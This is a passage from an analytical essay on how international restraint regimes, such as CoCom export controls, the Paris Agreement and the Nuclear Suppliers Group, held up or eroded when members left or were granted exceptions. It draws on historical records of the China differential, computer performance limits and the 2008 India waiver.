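The 2024 study then compares an organisation's risk of death in the year after a withdrawal with the usual risk, allowing for factors such as its size, region and purpose. Withdrawals in general made no statistically significant difference, but withdrawals and deaths are both so rare that the estimate is very imprecise. Converted into a ratio, the estimated risk after a withdrawal is 1.6 times the usual level, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 6.4, so the study could have missed a severalfold increase.

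The answer also depends on how the analysis is done. An earlier draft of *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, concluded that withdrawal by several members contributes to an organisation's death. The published version finds no significant effect.

Who leaves matters more. After a founding member withdrew, an organisation's risk of death was about five times the usual level, though here too the interval is wide, from 1.4 to 20. Founders may take some of the organisation's legitimacy with them. They may also leave because it is already failing.

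More surprisingly, the study finds that organisations were less likely to die after an economically powerful member left, and suggests that such exits prompt reform or unite the remaining members. Exits may sometimes do this, as at UNIDO in the 1990s, but the statistical result is weak evidence of it. The estimated risk is practically zero, which usually means a category contains no deaths, so presumably no organisation in the data happened to die in the year after a powerful member announced its exit. Of the 51 organisations that lost such a member, 44 survived and five died later.

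Organisations also lasted longer when a state that had left later rejoined. This is partly automatic, because a state can't rejoin an organisation that no longer exists.

Three of those five defunct organisations were commodity groups, which resemble supply limits more than most organisations in the sample do. The International Bauxite Association brought together countries that mined bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Australia, which produced 30% of the world's supply, announced its departure in 1991, and the association later dissolved after losing several key members and running short of money. The International Tin Council tried to keep tin prices up, but demand was falling and producers outside the council were adding to the supply. The United States and Brazil declined to sign its renewed treaty in 1982, and the council dissolved in 1990.

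These groups withheld goods to raise the price, whereas an export control regime withholds them to deny someone a capability. Both kinds of restraint work only while the members control enough of the supply. The average organisation in the sample does not withhold goods, so its resilience is a poor guide to what happens when a large supplier leaves.

### The Paris Agreement, and the difference between staying and complying

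The Paris Agreement on climate change is the best-known recent case of a leading state leaving an agreement without others formally following. The United States announced its exit in 2017, had left by November 2020 and rejoined in early 2021. No other party left in the meantime. After the second American withdrawal, Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, again judged a cascade of exits unlikely, because public support for global agreements remains largely intact even when a central power disengages. Public support makes it easier for governments to stay, but it doesn't show how much they will do under an agreement.

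Under the Paris Agreement, each government sets its own target for emissions, and no one can force it to meet that target. A government that wants to do less can lower its ambitions and remain a member. No other member followed the United States out, which may show that the others valued the agreement, or only that staying required very little of them. Finding out whether the American exit weakened the limit would require comparing the other members' targets and policies with what they would otherwise have adopted. This is much harder than counting members, since energy prices and elections also change those policies.

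Much of the argument about performance so far rests on forecasts. Inside Climate News' *Climate Cooperation Will Suffer as the U.S. Disengages From International Commitments* cites experts who expect American withdrawals to weaken international governance. The Loop's *US withdrawal from major environmental international organisations weakens its credibility* warns of a race to the bottom on carbon rules, though among American states competing for industry rather than among countries.

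The remaining members can also do more once a state has left. After the United States left the World Health Organization, the other members concluded a treaty on pandemics. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas doubt that those members could have agreed on something so broad and binding if the United States had still been involved, though they add that the treaty may cover fewer countries as a result. This is a guess, but a plausible one, since states that leave tend to want something different from the rest.

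The American withdrawals went further in January 2026, when a presidential memorandum covered 66 bodies and agreements, as Zelinsky (2026) describes in *The Cost of US Withdrawal From 66 International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*. They include the United Nations climate convention, on which the Paris Agreement rests, and Resources' *America's Great Global Governance Withdrawal Risks Global Climate Action* argues that this exit may be lasting. The total of 66 exaggerates the break, however. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and only a handful of those are on the list. Some of the listed bodies, such as the United Nations University, don't have states as members.

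### What the figures leave out

Schmidt studied registered treaties, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied treaty-based organisations with a secretariat. Neither dataset was designed for informal arrangements such as the export control regimes, so the results apply to those regimes only by analogy.

Both datasets also miss states that stop complying without formally withdrawing, because the United Nations records a withdrawal only when a state submits one. Neither would have counted Britain's decision on the China embargo in 1957. States that do submit a withdrawal nearly always follow the rules. The state leaving gave too little notice in only two of Schmidt's 222 first exits. Britain gave four days instead of three months when it left an agreement on visas for refugees, and China gave none when it left the International Rice Commission.

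There are also few exits by great powers. The 2024 study counts a member as economically powerful if it is in the top fifth of the membership by economic output or among the three largest economies, so a member of a small organisation can qualify with a modest economy. The United States withdrew from 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011, and according to the study, none of them ceased to exist. That count apparently leaves out the Tin Council, where the United States let its membership lapse. Heinkelmann-Wild (2021) observes in *After Exit* that some institutions decay without the hegemon while others prove resilient, and looks to alternative leaders and the institutions' own authority for an explanation.

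Powerful states also choose which institutions to leave. The United States has kept its seat at the World Bank, where it has the largest share of the votes, and in the United Nations, where it has a veto in the Security Council. It has mostly left bodies in which it had less influence. If powerful states tend to abandon the arrangements that matter least to them, the survival of those arrangements is weak evidence of what would happen if one abandoned a limit on which its rivals' security depended. States also leave agreements that are already failing, which makes exits look more destructive than they are. These biases are opposed, and nobody has measured which is larger.

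## How did the Cold War technology embargo survive its members' departures?

The counts of treaty exits leave out informal arrangements. The most important of these during the Cold War was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which the United States and its allies used from January 1950 to March 1994 to keep goods of military value from the communist states. Britain abandoned the stricter embargo on China in 1957, France sometimes bypassed the rules, and the United States later removed sensitive sales to China from the committee's control. CoCom survived these departures, though its limits came to cover less.

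### An embargo without a treaty

The founders worked out the framework in secret in 1949, and several European governments doubted that an embargo was even legal. Probably nobody wrote the understanding down, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. No treaty obliged members to follow the committee's decisions. The committee grew from seven members to fifteen by 1953: Japan, West Germany and every NATO country except Iceland. Sweden and Switzerland, which made some of the same products, stayed outside but cooperated informally.

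CoCom kept separate lists of munitions, nuclear goods and industrial goods. Members argued mostly about the industrial list, because it covered dual-use items such as jet engines and computers. They divided it into three grades, agreeing not to sell first-grade goods without the committee's permission and to sell second-grade goods only in limited quantities. They could sell third-grade goods freely, as long as they reported the sales and watched how buyers used the goods.

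Every decision had to be unanimous, so any one government could stop the others from adding or removing an item. A government that wanted to sell a first-grade item had to ask a weekly meeting in Paris for an exception, which covered only that sale. If the others refused, it could declare that its national interest required the sale and go ahead. Governments did this only about a dozen times in thirty years. More often they kept a difficult case away from the committee and settled it among themselves, as Britain did when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China.

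American aid held the group together at first. In 1949 Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in American aid, while its trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. By 1955 aid had fallen to $2.0 billion and the trade had grown to $2.5 billion. An American law, the Battle Act, provided for cutting off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods, but the United States never did so.

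Members still found the committee useful after the aid had shrunk. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that without it Japan would be less careful about what it sold to Eastern Europe. Japan could cite the list as its reason for refusing when China or the Soviet Union pressed it to sell ships or aircraft, much as Schelling's hockey players could have cited a league rule as their reason for wearing helmets. Members also gave up fairly little trade by holding back. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* notes that trade between the blocs was limited, partly because China and the Soviet Union did not seek open trade with the West.

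### Britain drops the China list

During the Korean War, the members set up a China Committee to run a longer embargo list for China than for the Soviet bloc. The gap between the two lists, which officials called the China differential, widened in 1954, when the members cut the Soviet list from 265 items to 170 and left China's in place. Gray, in *Letter From the Assistant Secretary of Defense for International Security Affairs*, described what only the China list covered: most machine tools, copper wire, crude petroleum, mining machinery, cargo ships and many other ordinary industrial goods.

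In December 1955, after Britain had threatened to drop the differential on its own unless Washington agreed by 15 January, Gray warned that other members needed the China trade even more than Britain did. He thought they would stop believing that Washington took the controls seriously if it was conciliatory. In *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, Secretary of State Dulles told Harold Macmillan, Britain's foreign secretary, that unilateral action would bring "a collapse of the entire cooperative structure", and Macmillan agreed to wait.

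The members then used exceptions to get much of what they wanted. Kalijarvi (1957) reported in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs* that exceptions for China rose from $3 million in 1954 to $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956, and that they had "seriously weakened" the controls. The 1956 figure equals about two-fifths of China's recorded purchases from the members that year. So the China limit had eroded badly before any member openly departed from it.

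In May 1957, the embargo's members still restricted more exports to China than to the Soviet bloc. France proposed to phase out this differential within a year, and the United States offered to free many items in return for tighter control of the rest. Neither plan won unanimous support, so a few delegations drafted a compromise. The United States and a majority of the members accepted it, but Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected it, and Japan and Canada reserved their positions, according to the CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957). A week later, Britain announced that it would use the Soviet list for both China and the Soviet bloc. It would also immediately grant licences to export to China any goods that exporters could already send to the Soviet bloc without one. Hansard records that when Lloyd announced this, the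 Labour MP Kenneth Younger complained that the talks had really gone on for more than three years.

Time reported that Norway followed immediately. By 12 September, American officials were telling the National Security Council that the multilateral controls on trade with China "had disappeared". *Memorandum of Discussion at the 336th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, shows that the government decided to keep its own total embargo and not to punish the allies for what they had already done. It would ask them one by one to keep some differential, which Clarence Randall, who presented the policy, called "largely a pious hope".

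Randall thought that the American embargo now penalised American businesses and pushed China's trade towards the Soviet Union. Dulles replied that if Washington relaxed it, weaker Asian allies might give way to Chinese pressure. Richard Nixon, then vice president, sided with Dulles, but lifted the embargo as president in 1971. The United States, the strongest member, had kept the limit for fourteen years after its partners abandoned it. China could buy almost anything the United States made from other countries, so the CIA estimated that the embargo hurt China mainly by closing the American market to Chinese goods.

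Seven members, including Britain, Japan, France and West Germany, had objected to the differential on principle before Britain acted, which suggests that members abandoned it more because of a shared grievance than because they were following Britain. But the response to the compromise of May 1957 shows that Britain's decision also mattered. Six members had rejected the compromise or held back, so the majority that accepted it must have come from the other nine, which included France and West Germany. Within four months these governments had also stopped applying the China list, a retreat that would probably have been slower without Britain's decision.

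Dulles correctly predicted what would happen to the China list, but he was wrong about the embargo's structure. The members fell back on the Soviet list, which they had never stopped applying. Relations between London and Washington hardly suffered. President Eisenhower admitted at a news conference that he saw little advantage in the differential, and Macmillan thanked him in *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower* for helping to keep things quiet.

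At the next review, in 1958, the members argued for five months before cutting the common list from 181 items to 118 and lifting the controls on quantities, according to Time's *Cutting the List*. Britain's departure was not the only cause, because tension with the Soviet Union had eased and Eisenhower thought many of the controls futile. In 1959 the members removed five items from the embargo list and added five others. Most of them also wanted to free three kinds of communications equipment for civilian use, with exporters notifying the committee after the sale, but the United States insisted on consultation beforehand. The equipment stayed on the list because a change needed unanimity, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. From the mid-1960s to 1976, the list stayed at around 150 items.

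A large supplier can therefore abandon one part of an embargo without destroying the rest. But Britain was not CoCom's strongest member, and it abandoned a limit that was stricter than the common standard while still observing that standard. The goods also made little difference to China's military supplies in the short run. The CIA thought China already obtained many of them by transshipment and would gain about $35 million a year from lower prices and transport costs, unless the members relaxed other rules as well. The outcome might have been quite different if the United States had abandoned the Soviet list in 1957.

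### Computers for China

The United States led a later departure, over computers, which CoCom had controlled since 1958. Those controls are the closest precedent for a limit on AI compute. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) uses archives in several countries to trace computer sales to China from 1968 to 1980.

In 1968 Britain and Japan wanted to sell computers to China, but the United States did not want to sell any, because computers could help improve nuclear warheads and missiles. The members then created a second China differential by simplifying the licensing of 42 items for the Soviet Union but not for China, which was testing nuclear weapons. After Nixon opened relations with Beijing, they gradually removed this differential too, and by March 1975 it applied only to computers.

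The United States changed its position partly because American companies were losing sales. They made the most advanced machines, which were the most likely to exceed the limit. The State Department concluded in 1972 that the differential hurt the United States more than its allies. Two years later, Nixon stopped American rules from treating computer exports to China differently from those to the Soviet Union.

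In February 1975 the American company Burroughs applied to sell China a B-7700, a large general-purpose computer. The US government refused. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, told Deng Xiaoping, China's vice premier, that American policy ruled out selling China or the Soviet Union a machine that performed ten million operations per second.

The other machine, a Cyber 172, was about as sophisticated, but the French subsidiary of an American company wanted to sell it only for processing seismic data in the search for offshore oil. American officials first asked for restrictions on its use at the data centre for at least three years. China would not accept inspections, so the company proposed to station a technician there for eighteen months as part of a service contract. The Chinese importer agreed in principle but would not give the technician full access to the computer. The United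 States approved the sale anyway in October 1976, after months of French pressure, and the machine arrived in 1979.

This was a weak safeguard, because a technician might notice if the centre stopped processing seismic data but would find it much harder to notice a weapons calculation running at night. The arrangement still shows how a limit on performance can become a condition on use when exporters are impatient and the machine has a plausible civilian purpose.

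By 1979 the United States was moving sensitive sales out of CoCom. The State Department told allies to raise them directly with Washington and to avoid discussing special treatment for China in the committee. Japanese officials complained privately that the United States and Britain were putting diplomatic goals above the committee's procedures, but decided to accept this calmly. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Washington proposed that CoCom openly favour China over the Soviet Union, and the members largely agreed. By 1981 computers made up 41% of the American export licences processed for China, up from 22% in 1979.

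When the United States, the strongest member, loosened the limits on China, the others followed, as they had followed Britain. The limits on the Soviet Union survived because China's new position gave the members a reason to treat the two countries differently. West German officials had feared that CoCom might disintegrate if it favoured one communist country over another, but it held together. Gong argues that the negotiations over sales to China increased trust among the allies. This may be true, but the Japanese complaints suggest that the trust was uneven.

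### Did exceptions save the embargo or empty it?

CoCom approved nearly every exception its members asked for. It refused 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977, and the United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. Computers accounted for 63% of the 1977 total. The United States, which had the strictest controls, made almost half the requests.

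These figures can support the view that exceptions left the embargo with little effect, and a French official told the Office of Technology Assessment that CoCom "doesn't matter" when a country's real interests are at stake. But a low refusal rate is a poor measure of how much an embargo prevents. Exporters don't usually spend months applying for a sale they expect the committee to refuse, and they may have reduced a machine's capabilities or accepted conditions before applying.

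The opposite view is that exceptions kept the embargo alive by letting members make important sales without leaving. A State Department paper from the 1950s, published by the Office of the Historian, argued that some flexibility over China would remove part of the allies' reason for reopening the whole question. Exceptions also helped Washington avoid a fight over the Battle Act, since a CoCom-approved sale gave the president grounds for continuing aid. In 1979 American officials still thought that the informal system worked surprisingly well and that pressure for major change might end it.

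Britain abandoned the China list, despite its flexibility, the year after exceptions reached $79 million. The procedure that members used for exceptions may explain why. According to the CIA, one procedure required them to consult the others before a sale and justify it. Another, for most goods found only on the China list, let them report the sale afterwards, and they used this one most freely as exceptions rose in late 1956. The other members then had no chance to refuse or attach conditions, so in practice each government decided for itself. The United States had good reason to reject the same arrangement for communications equipment in 1959.

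This evidence suggests that exceptions can help a limit survive if they need prior consent, but tend to undo it if they only have to be reported. However, waiting for consent can delay sales. CoCom was supposed to decide within 18 days, but American reviews often took far longer, and some European businesses suspected that Washington was holding up their sales to help American competitors.

### A pipeline and some milling machines

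In the 1980s the United States tried to make its allies observe a limit they had not agreed to. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan banned American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which was building a pipeline to carry gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence. American controls had already bound foreign subsidiaries in the late 1950s, as Kearns described in *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of Commerce*.

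John Brown Engineering, a Scottish company, made turbines for the pipeline with parts from the American firm General Electric. In 1971 the British government had asked Washington for permission before John Brown sold similar turbines to China, but this time it ordered the company to ignore the American ban. France, West Germany and Italy also told their companies to honour their contracts. Washington penalised several of the companies, then lifted the sanctions in November 1982, when the allies agreed to study their economic relations with the Soviet bloc and to strengthen CoCom's controls.

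The dispute was bitter, but no member left CoCom over it. The pipeline equipment was not on the common embargo list, so the Europeans could defy the United States without departing from the agreed limit. Coercion failed because the allies had jobs and gas supplies at stake, and because European governments could protect their companies at home, though not their access to American parts.

The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair, by contrast, was a hidden violation of the common rules. From 1982 to 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese manufacturer, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the controllers. Toshiba Machine had obtained its licence by telling Japanese officials that the machines were a much simpler model. An employee of a trading company involved in the sale informed CoCom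 in 1985, but the Japanese authorities found nothing wrong at first, and the case became public only in 1987.

American officials said the machines had helped make Soviet submarines quieter, but sceptics pointed out that the Soviet navy had begun quieting its submarines before the machines arrived. The political effect was clearer. Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to the communist bloc for a year, increased its penalties and hired more licensing staff, and Norway tightened its controls. In 1988 Congress barred imports from the offending companies for three years. Discovery led to stricter enforcement partly because the sellers had deceived their own governments, which could restore trust by punishing them. A government that had secretly approved the sale would have found it much harder to restore trust.

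### Why CoCom ended and its successor was weaker

CoCom's members closed it because the states it was created to restrain had changed, not because any member had departed from its limits. As communist governments fell in Eastern Europe, the members removed about a quarter of the industrial list in 1990 and replaced the rest with a shorter "core list" in 1991. Soon they were helping Russia reform its economy while maintaining an embargo designed to hold it back. In November 1993 they agreed to dissolve the committee and negotiate a broader arrangement.

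The Wassenaar Arrangement, which 33 states had founded by 1996, has no equivalent of CoCom's veto over exports. A government that sells a sensitive dual-use item after another member has refused a similar sale only has to report the sale afterwards. This rule resembles the weaker of the two exceptions procedures of the 1950s, except that it applies to the whole arrangement.

The United States had wanted stronger rules for the Wassenaar Arrangement, including consultation before sensitive sales, but its allies no longer saw why they should let Washington block their exports. The members also had no common enemy. American officials were worried about Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, while several European governments wanted to trade with Iran. Russia, once the main target of the embargo, was now a member with arms of its own to sell. A veto over exports would have required all the members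 to agree on which countries were dangerous.

### How the computer limits rose

Computer controls had always needed a numerical limit on how powerful a machine a buyer could have. Officials negotiated a limit between what communist countries could make or buy elsewhere and what military users needed. As computers improved, machines as powerful as those once used in weapons laboratories became ordinary office equipment, so a fixed limit would eventually have covered almost every computer on sale.

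Suppliers outside CoCom added to the pressure. In 1989 the American commerce secretary, Robert Mosbacher, lifted controls on a common class of personal computer over the Defense Department's objections, because buyers could get similar machines from those suppliers. Keeping the controls would only have cost American companies sales.

In its 1991 core list, CoCom measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops) and set the general limit at 12.5. Officials multiplied the speed of a processor handling L-bit numbers by 1/3 + L/96, so a 64-bit processor's speed counted in full and a 32-bit processor's at two-thirds. When several processors shared a memory, the fastest counted in full and each of the others at 75%.

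This formula could rate any design, but it also showed how easily a buyer might exceed a limit. Suppose a 64-bit processor performs 500 million operations per second. Four of them rate 500 + 3 × 375 = 1,625 Mtops, and six rate 2,375. If the limit is 2,000, a buyer can legally import the four-processor machine and add two processors later.

As CoCom closed in 1994, the United States stopped requiring individual licences for most civilian sales of computers up to 1,000 Mtops to Russia and China. It then set separate limits for military and civilian buyers in about 50 countries, including Russia, China, India and Pakistan, and repeatedly raised those limits.

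| Year | Limit for military buyers (Mtops) | Limit for civilian buyers (Mtops) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose about 27-fold in six years, doubling roughly every 15 months. American computer makers pressed hard for the changes, arguing that they were losing sales to foreign rivals because licensing was slow. The Clinton administration was also keen to increase exports.

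In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) gave the policy a more careful justification. They argued that a limit makes sense only if it lies above the level of machines that governments can no longer control and below the level that important military work requires. Small, easily upgraded machines sold in large numbers are hard to control whatever the law requires. If these become powerful enough for the military work, no useful limit remains.

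The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, criticised the administration in *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) for relying on that study. The study offered little evidence that machines at the new limits were already impossible to control. American makers also faced limited foreign competition at these speeds. On this view, the United States gave up some of its control before technology forced it to.

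In 1996 Silicon Graphics, an American company, sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. Congress responded in 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the government before they sold machines above 2,000 Mtops to the countries in the table's group, even to civilian buyers. The requirement slowed the decontrol for a while, but the administration could raise this threshold too, after giving Congress time to object, and did so from 1999 onwards.

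## What did the 2008 exception for India do to nuclear export rules?

CoCom's members normally approved exceptions one sale at a time, but the exception that the Nuclear Suppliers Group granted on 6 September 2008 covered a whole country and had no end date. It let members sell reactors, fuel and other nuclear goods to India, which had nuclear weapons and had never signed the NPT. China then went ahead with two more reactors for Pakistan, which also had nuclear weapons and was outside the treaty, but had no exception. China may well have planned these sales before the group's decision, so they were not necessarily a result of it.

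### The rule, and Russia's ways around it

Seven supplier states founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Canada and the United States said that India had made the device with materials they had supplied for peaceful use. The group's first guidelines, from 1978, required international inspection only of the goods that members sold, so a buyer could run an uninspected weapons programme alongside an inspected foreign reactor.

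The members closed this gap at a meeting in Warsaw in April 1992. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) announced that significant new exports to non-nuclear-weapon states would now require the buyer to accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspection of all its nuclear activities, a condition known as full-scope safeguards. India was not one of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT, so it could have met this condition only by opening its weapons programme to inspectors responsible for verifying that it had no such programme.

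Two clauses still allowed sales without full-scope safeguards. The first let a member carry out agreements it had made before April 1992, or before it joined the group if it joined later. Diplomats call such sales "grandfathered". The second let a member, in exceptional cases, send goods that an existing plant needed to run safely.

*A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs, 2017) recounts how Russia used both clauses to sell to India. To supply power reactors, Russia relied on a 1988 agreement with India. The United States asked for proof that this agreement had included a commercial contract for the reactors, but Russia provided none and the sale went ahead despite objections. In 2001 Russia shipped fuel to two American-supplied reactors at Tarapur, citing safety. Almost every other member thought this broke the guidelines, and Russia suspended the shipments in 2004, possibly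 because of their objections.

### How India won its exception

On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that they would seek to open nuclear trade with India. According to *Global implications of the U.S.-India deal* (Perkovich, 2009), the plan's American advocates expected China to become a rival and wanted a strong, friendly India beside it. They also thought that non-proliferation rules restrained harmless states and failed to stop dangerous ones. They persuaded Bush to tell his negotiators that the deal should not constrain India's strategic capabilities.

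American officials first considered asking the group to set criteria that India would have to meet. Instead the United States, France and Russia, which all hoped to sell India reactors, insisted on an exception for India alone. Hibbs suggests they may have worried that Israel or Pakistan would meet general criteria and demand the same treatment. Naming one country made the exception harder to use as a precedent, but also made it look more like a favour to a friend. Perkovich reports complaints from more than a dozen countries that Washington was changing the rules to suit its own view of who its friends were.

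The plan to exempt India seems to have changed how Nuclear Suppliers Group members behaved even before they voted on it. In 2006 Russia used the safety clause to justify sending fuel to the Tarapur reactors, as it had in 2001, but this time few members objected.

Members of the group proposed more than 50 amendments to the American draft in August 2008, according to Squassoni's *Missed Opportunity* (2008). Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the most prominent critics. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, said the United States had put strong pressure on six governments that openly opposed the deal. In September, members adopted the text by consensus with only a dozen changes, which Squassoni considered superficial.

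Any one government in the Nuclear Suppliers Group could have blocked the exception. Squassoni doubted that smaller countries could object for long when the United States, France and Russia all stood to gain. A veto might not have preserved the limit anyway, because the guidelines were voluntary. World Politics Review's *Principles and Proliferation* raised the possibility that the United States would proceed without the group's approval. The dissenters therefore had to weigh the exception against the risk that the group's strongest member would openly breach the guidelines.

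The *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lets the group's members sell to Indian civil facilities that the IAEA inspects. It records India's promises, including a continued halt to nuclear tests, but the permission doesn't lapse if India breaks them. Members can call a meeting if something worries them, and at each plenary they tell one another which transfers of reactors, fuel and similar goods they have approved.

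CoCom's experience suggested that exceptions do less damage when members must agree to each sale beforehand. For India, the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group approved a whole class of sales at once and afterwards received only reports. They had their best chance to attach conditions in 2008, but secured few of the ones they wanted.

### What India gave in return

The exception's defenders could point to real gains. According to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, India separated its civil and military nuclear facilities, put the civil ones under IAEA inspection and tightened its export controls. The 1992 rule had not stopped India from testing weapons again in 1998, so one could argue that the suppliers gave up an ineffective limit in exchange for inspections that might work. *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Singh, 2008)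 went further and called the decision a recognition of India's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials".

Perkovich was less impressed, because the UN Security Council already required every state to have effective export controls. He thought Washington should have asked India to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests and to stop making material for weapons. Those concessions would have offered something to the states that had given up nuclear weapons and now saw India receive benefits previously reserved for them.

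He also explained how civil trade could help a weapons programme. India was short of uranium, and eight of its reactors remained outside inspection. If it imported a tonne of uranium for an inspected reactor, it could use a tonne of its own in an uninspected one and extract plutonium for weapons from the spent fuel. In February 2009 India negotiated the purchase of 2,000 tonnes from Russia. A stockpile of imported fuel would also help it withstand a trade cut-off if it tested another weapon. Squassoni had wanted exports to stop automatically after such a test.

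The argument about what the exception made possible is sound, but it doesn't show how much extra plutonium India produced. Pakistan also had its own reasons to expand. When Perkovich wrote, it was building a third plutonium reactor that it had planned before the American-Indian deal.

Exporters gained business more slowly than they had hoped. The American company Westinghouse negotiated the outlines of a deal to sell six reactors, perhaps worth more than $20 billion, but by 2017 it was bankrupt and the deal needed reworking. A strict 2010 Indian law on accident liability discouraged foreign suppliers, according to Inter Press Service. Congress had also attached conditions to trade with India that the group's exception lacked, so American companies could sell less freely than their foreign competitors.

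### China's reactors in Pakistan

China joined the group in 2004. It had already contracted to build two power reactors at Chashma in Pakistan, and the clause on older agreements covered these.

Accounts differ on what else China told the other members when it joined. Hibbs (2011), in *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG*, cites people who were present as saying that China told the other members it did not intend to sell Pakistan more reactors and listed the goods it still had to deliver. In his 2017 article, he writes only that China said it would keep supplying fuel for the first two reactors and did not disclose plans for others. Breaking an assurance would be worse than not disclosing plans, but in both accounts the members had no warning of further sales.

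Hibbs also reports that Pakistani officials said in 2006 that China intended to export more reactors but would not announce them until India and the United States had approved their own agreement. A leaked cable from September of that year, US Embassy Beijing's *PRC/Pakistan* (2006), only partly supports this. A Chinese foreign ministry official told the embassy that talk of new reactors was "nonsense" and that China had no such plans at the time, but a Pakistani diplomat said that "no one should be surprised" if the two countries agreed on more.

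Pakistan announced plans for Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 in June 2008, three months before the exception, according to the Vivekananda International Foundation, another Indian think tank. In March 2010 Hibbs saw both reactors on a display panel at an industry exhibition in Beijing. China National Nuclear Corporation officials told him they had signed the final contract, The Washington Times (2010) reported.

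At the group's meeting that June, the United States and others asked China to explain. Its officials answered that all Chinese exports would follow the guidelines, which many took to mean that China considered the reactors grandfathered. A Chinese spokesperson cited an agreement with Pakistan from 2003, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks.

In 2006 the group's members had agreed that anyone who relied on an older deal must support the claim with documents such as commercial contracts, according to Eurasia Review's *‘Chinese Checkers’ At The Nuclear Suppliers Group*. China produced no contract. In 2011 it said it had told the IAEA in 2004 about its intended exports to Pakistan, but a declaration of intent to another organisation doesn't prove that a contract existed.

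The United States continued to contest the sales, but by 2017 the group as a whole had stopped pursuing the matter. *The Future of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs 2011) reports that some participants at a 2011 workshop already thought negotiating terms for Pakistan was not worth the effort just to stop a small amount of trade. The reactors would also be under IAEA inspection, which limited the immediate danger. China started building two reactors of a newer model in Pakistan in 2015 and 2016.

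### Did the exception cause the Chinese sales?

If the Pakistani officials were right, the group's decision in September 2008 can't have given China the idea, because China already had it in 2006. But China could have started planning in response to the American initiative, which Bush and Singh announced in July 2005. The Vivekananda International Foundation claims that China signed an agreement with Pakistan in 2005 that included eleven more reactors. The foundation is a partisan source on this subject, and even if its claim is correct, it matters whether the agreement came before or after the July announcement.

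A genuine contract from 2003 would prove that China had committed itself before the Americans and Indians announced anything, and it would justify the sale under the group's rules. China therefore had good reason to produce one. Its failure to do so makes the 2003 claim hard to accept, especially as China had apparently said nothing about further reactors in 2004.

Another possibility is that the exception gave China an excuse for sales it already wanted to make. This would explain why China let the exception for its rival India through when it could have blocked it. Hibbs suggests that China may have expected the exception to show that the inspection rule was no longer absolute, and so to weaken objections to its own exports. The two fuel shipments to Tarapur also support this possibility, because members tolerated in 2006 the kind of shipment they had condemned after 2001.

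If the cover provided by the India exception kept other members from objecting strongly enough to stop China, the exception helped cause the sales, even though China had planned them earlier. The record before 2005 doesn't settle this, since Russia suspended its fuel shipments after other members objected but sold the reactors anyway. China's sales look more like Russia's reactor sale, so China might well have gone ahead without the exception.

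Both the exception and the Chinese sales may instead have followed from a wider decline in restraint. Russia had stretched the rules before 2005, and from the late 1990s suppliers expected a boom in nuclear power. China also had reasons to sell to Pakistan that did not depend on the exception. Its state nuclear company wanted a record of selling reactors abroad, and its government wanted port access and other strategic benefits from Pakistan.

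Governments relaxed the rules for particular strategic partners, which is a narrower problem than a general decline of the rules. A general decline should have led suppliers to sell more freely to suspicious buyers everywhere, but Hibbs found that officials from member governments were still broadly confident that no supplier would willingly approve exports of controlled nuclear goods to proliferators.

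Records from Beijing between 2003 and 2008 could show which of these explanations is right. If officials there planned to sell only if India got its exception, the exception caused the sale. If they had already decided to sell but worried about the reaction, it gave them cover. If they meant to sell whatever happened, it made little difference. Based on the public evidence, China most likely had a plan by 2006, and the American initiative made it easier to carry out.

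### What was left of the inspection rule

No wave of departures followed the exception. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had 45 members in 2008 and 48 by 2017. Pakistan asked for the same treatment as India and did not get it, and Israel also remained under the rule.

The damage was greater than these facts suggest. States that joined the NPT without nuclear weapons must already accept inspection of all their nuclear activities, so the 1992 rule makes a practical difference mainly to India, Pakistan and Israel, and to North Korea since its disputed withdrawal from the treaty. The group survived, but this limit eroded badly, because India, a major buyer, is now exempt and a large supplier doesn't observe the rule for Pakistan.

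The rule still hurt Pakistan. The Pakistani diplomat quoted in the 2006 cable said that depending on one source of technology was dangerous and that his government wanted other nuclear partners. The other suppliers' restraint left it few options, although China's generous financing must have softened the effect.

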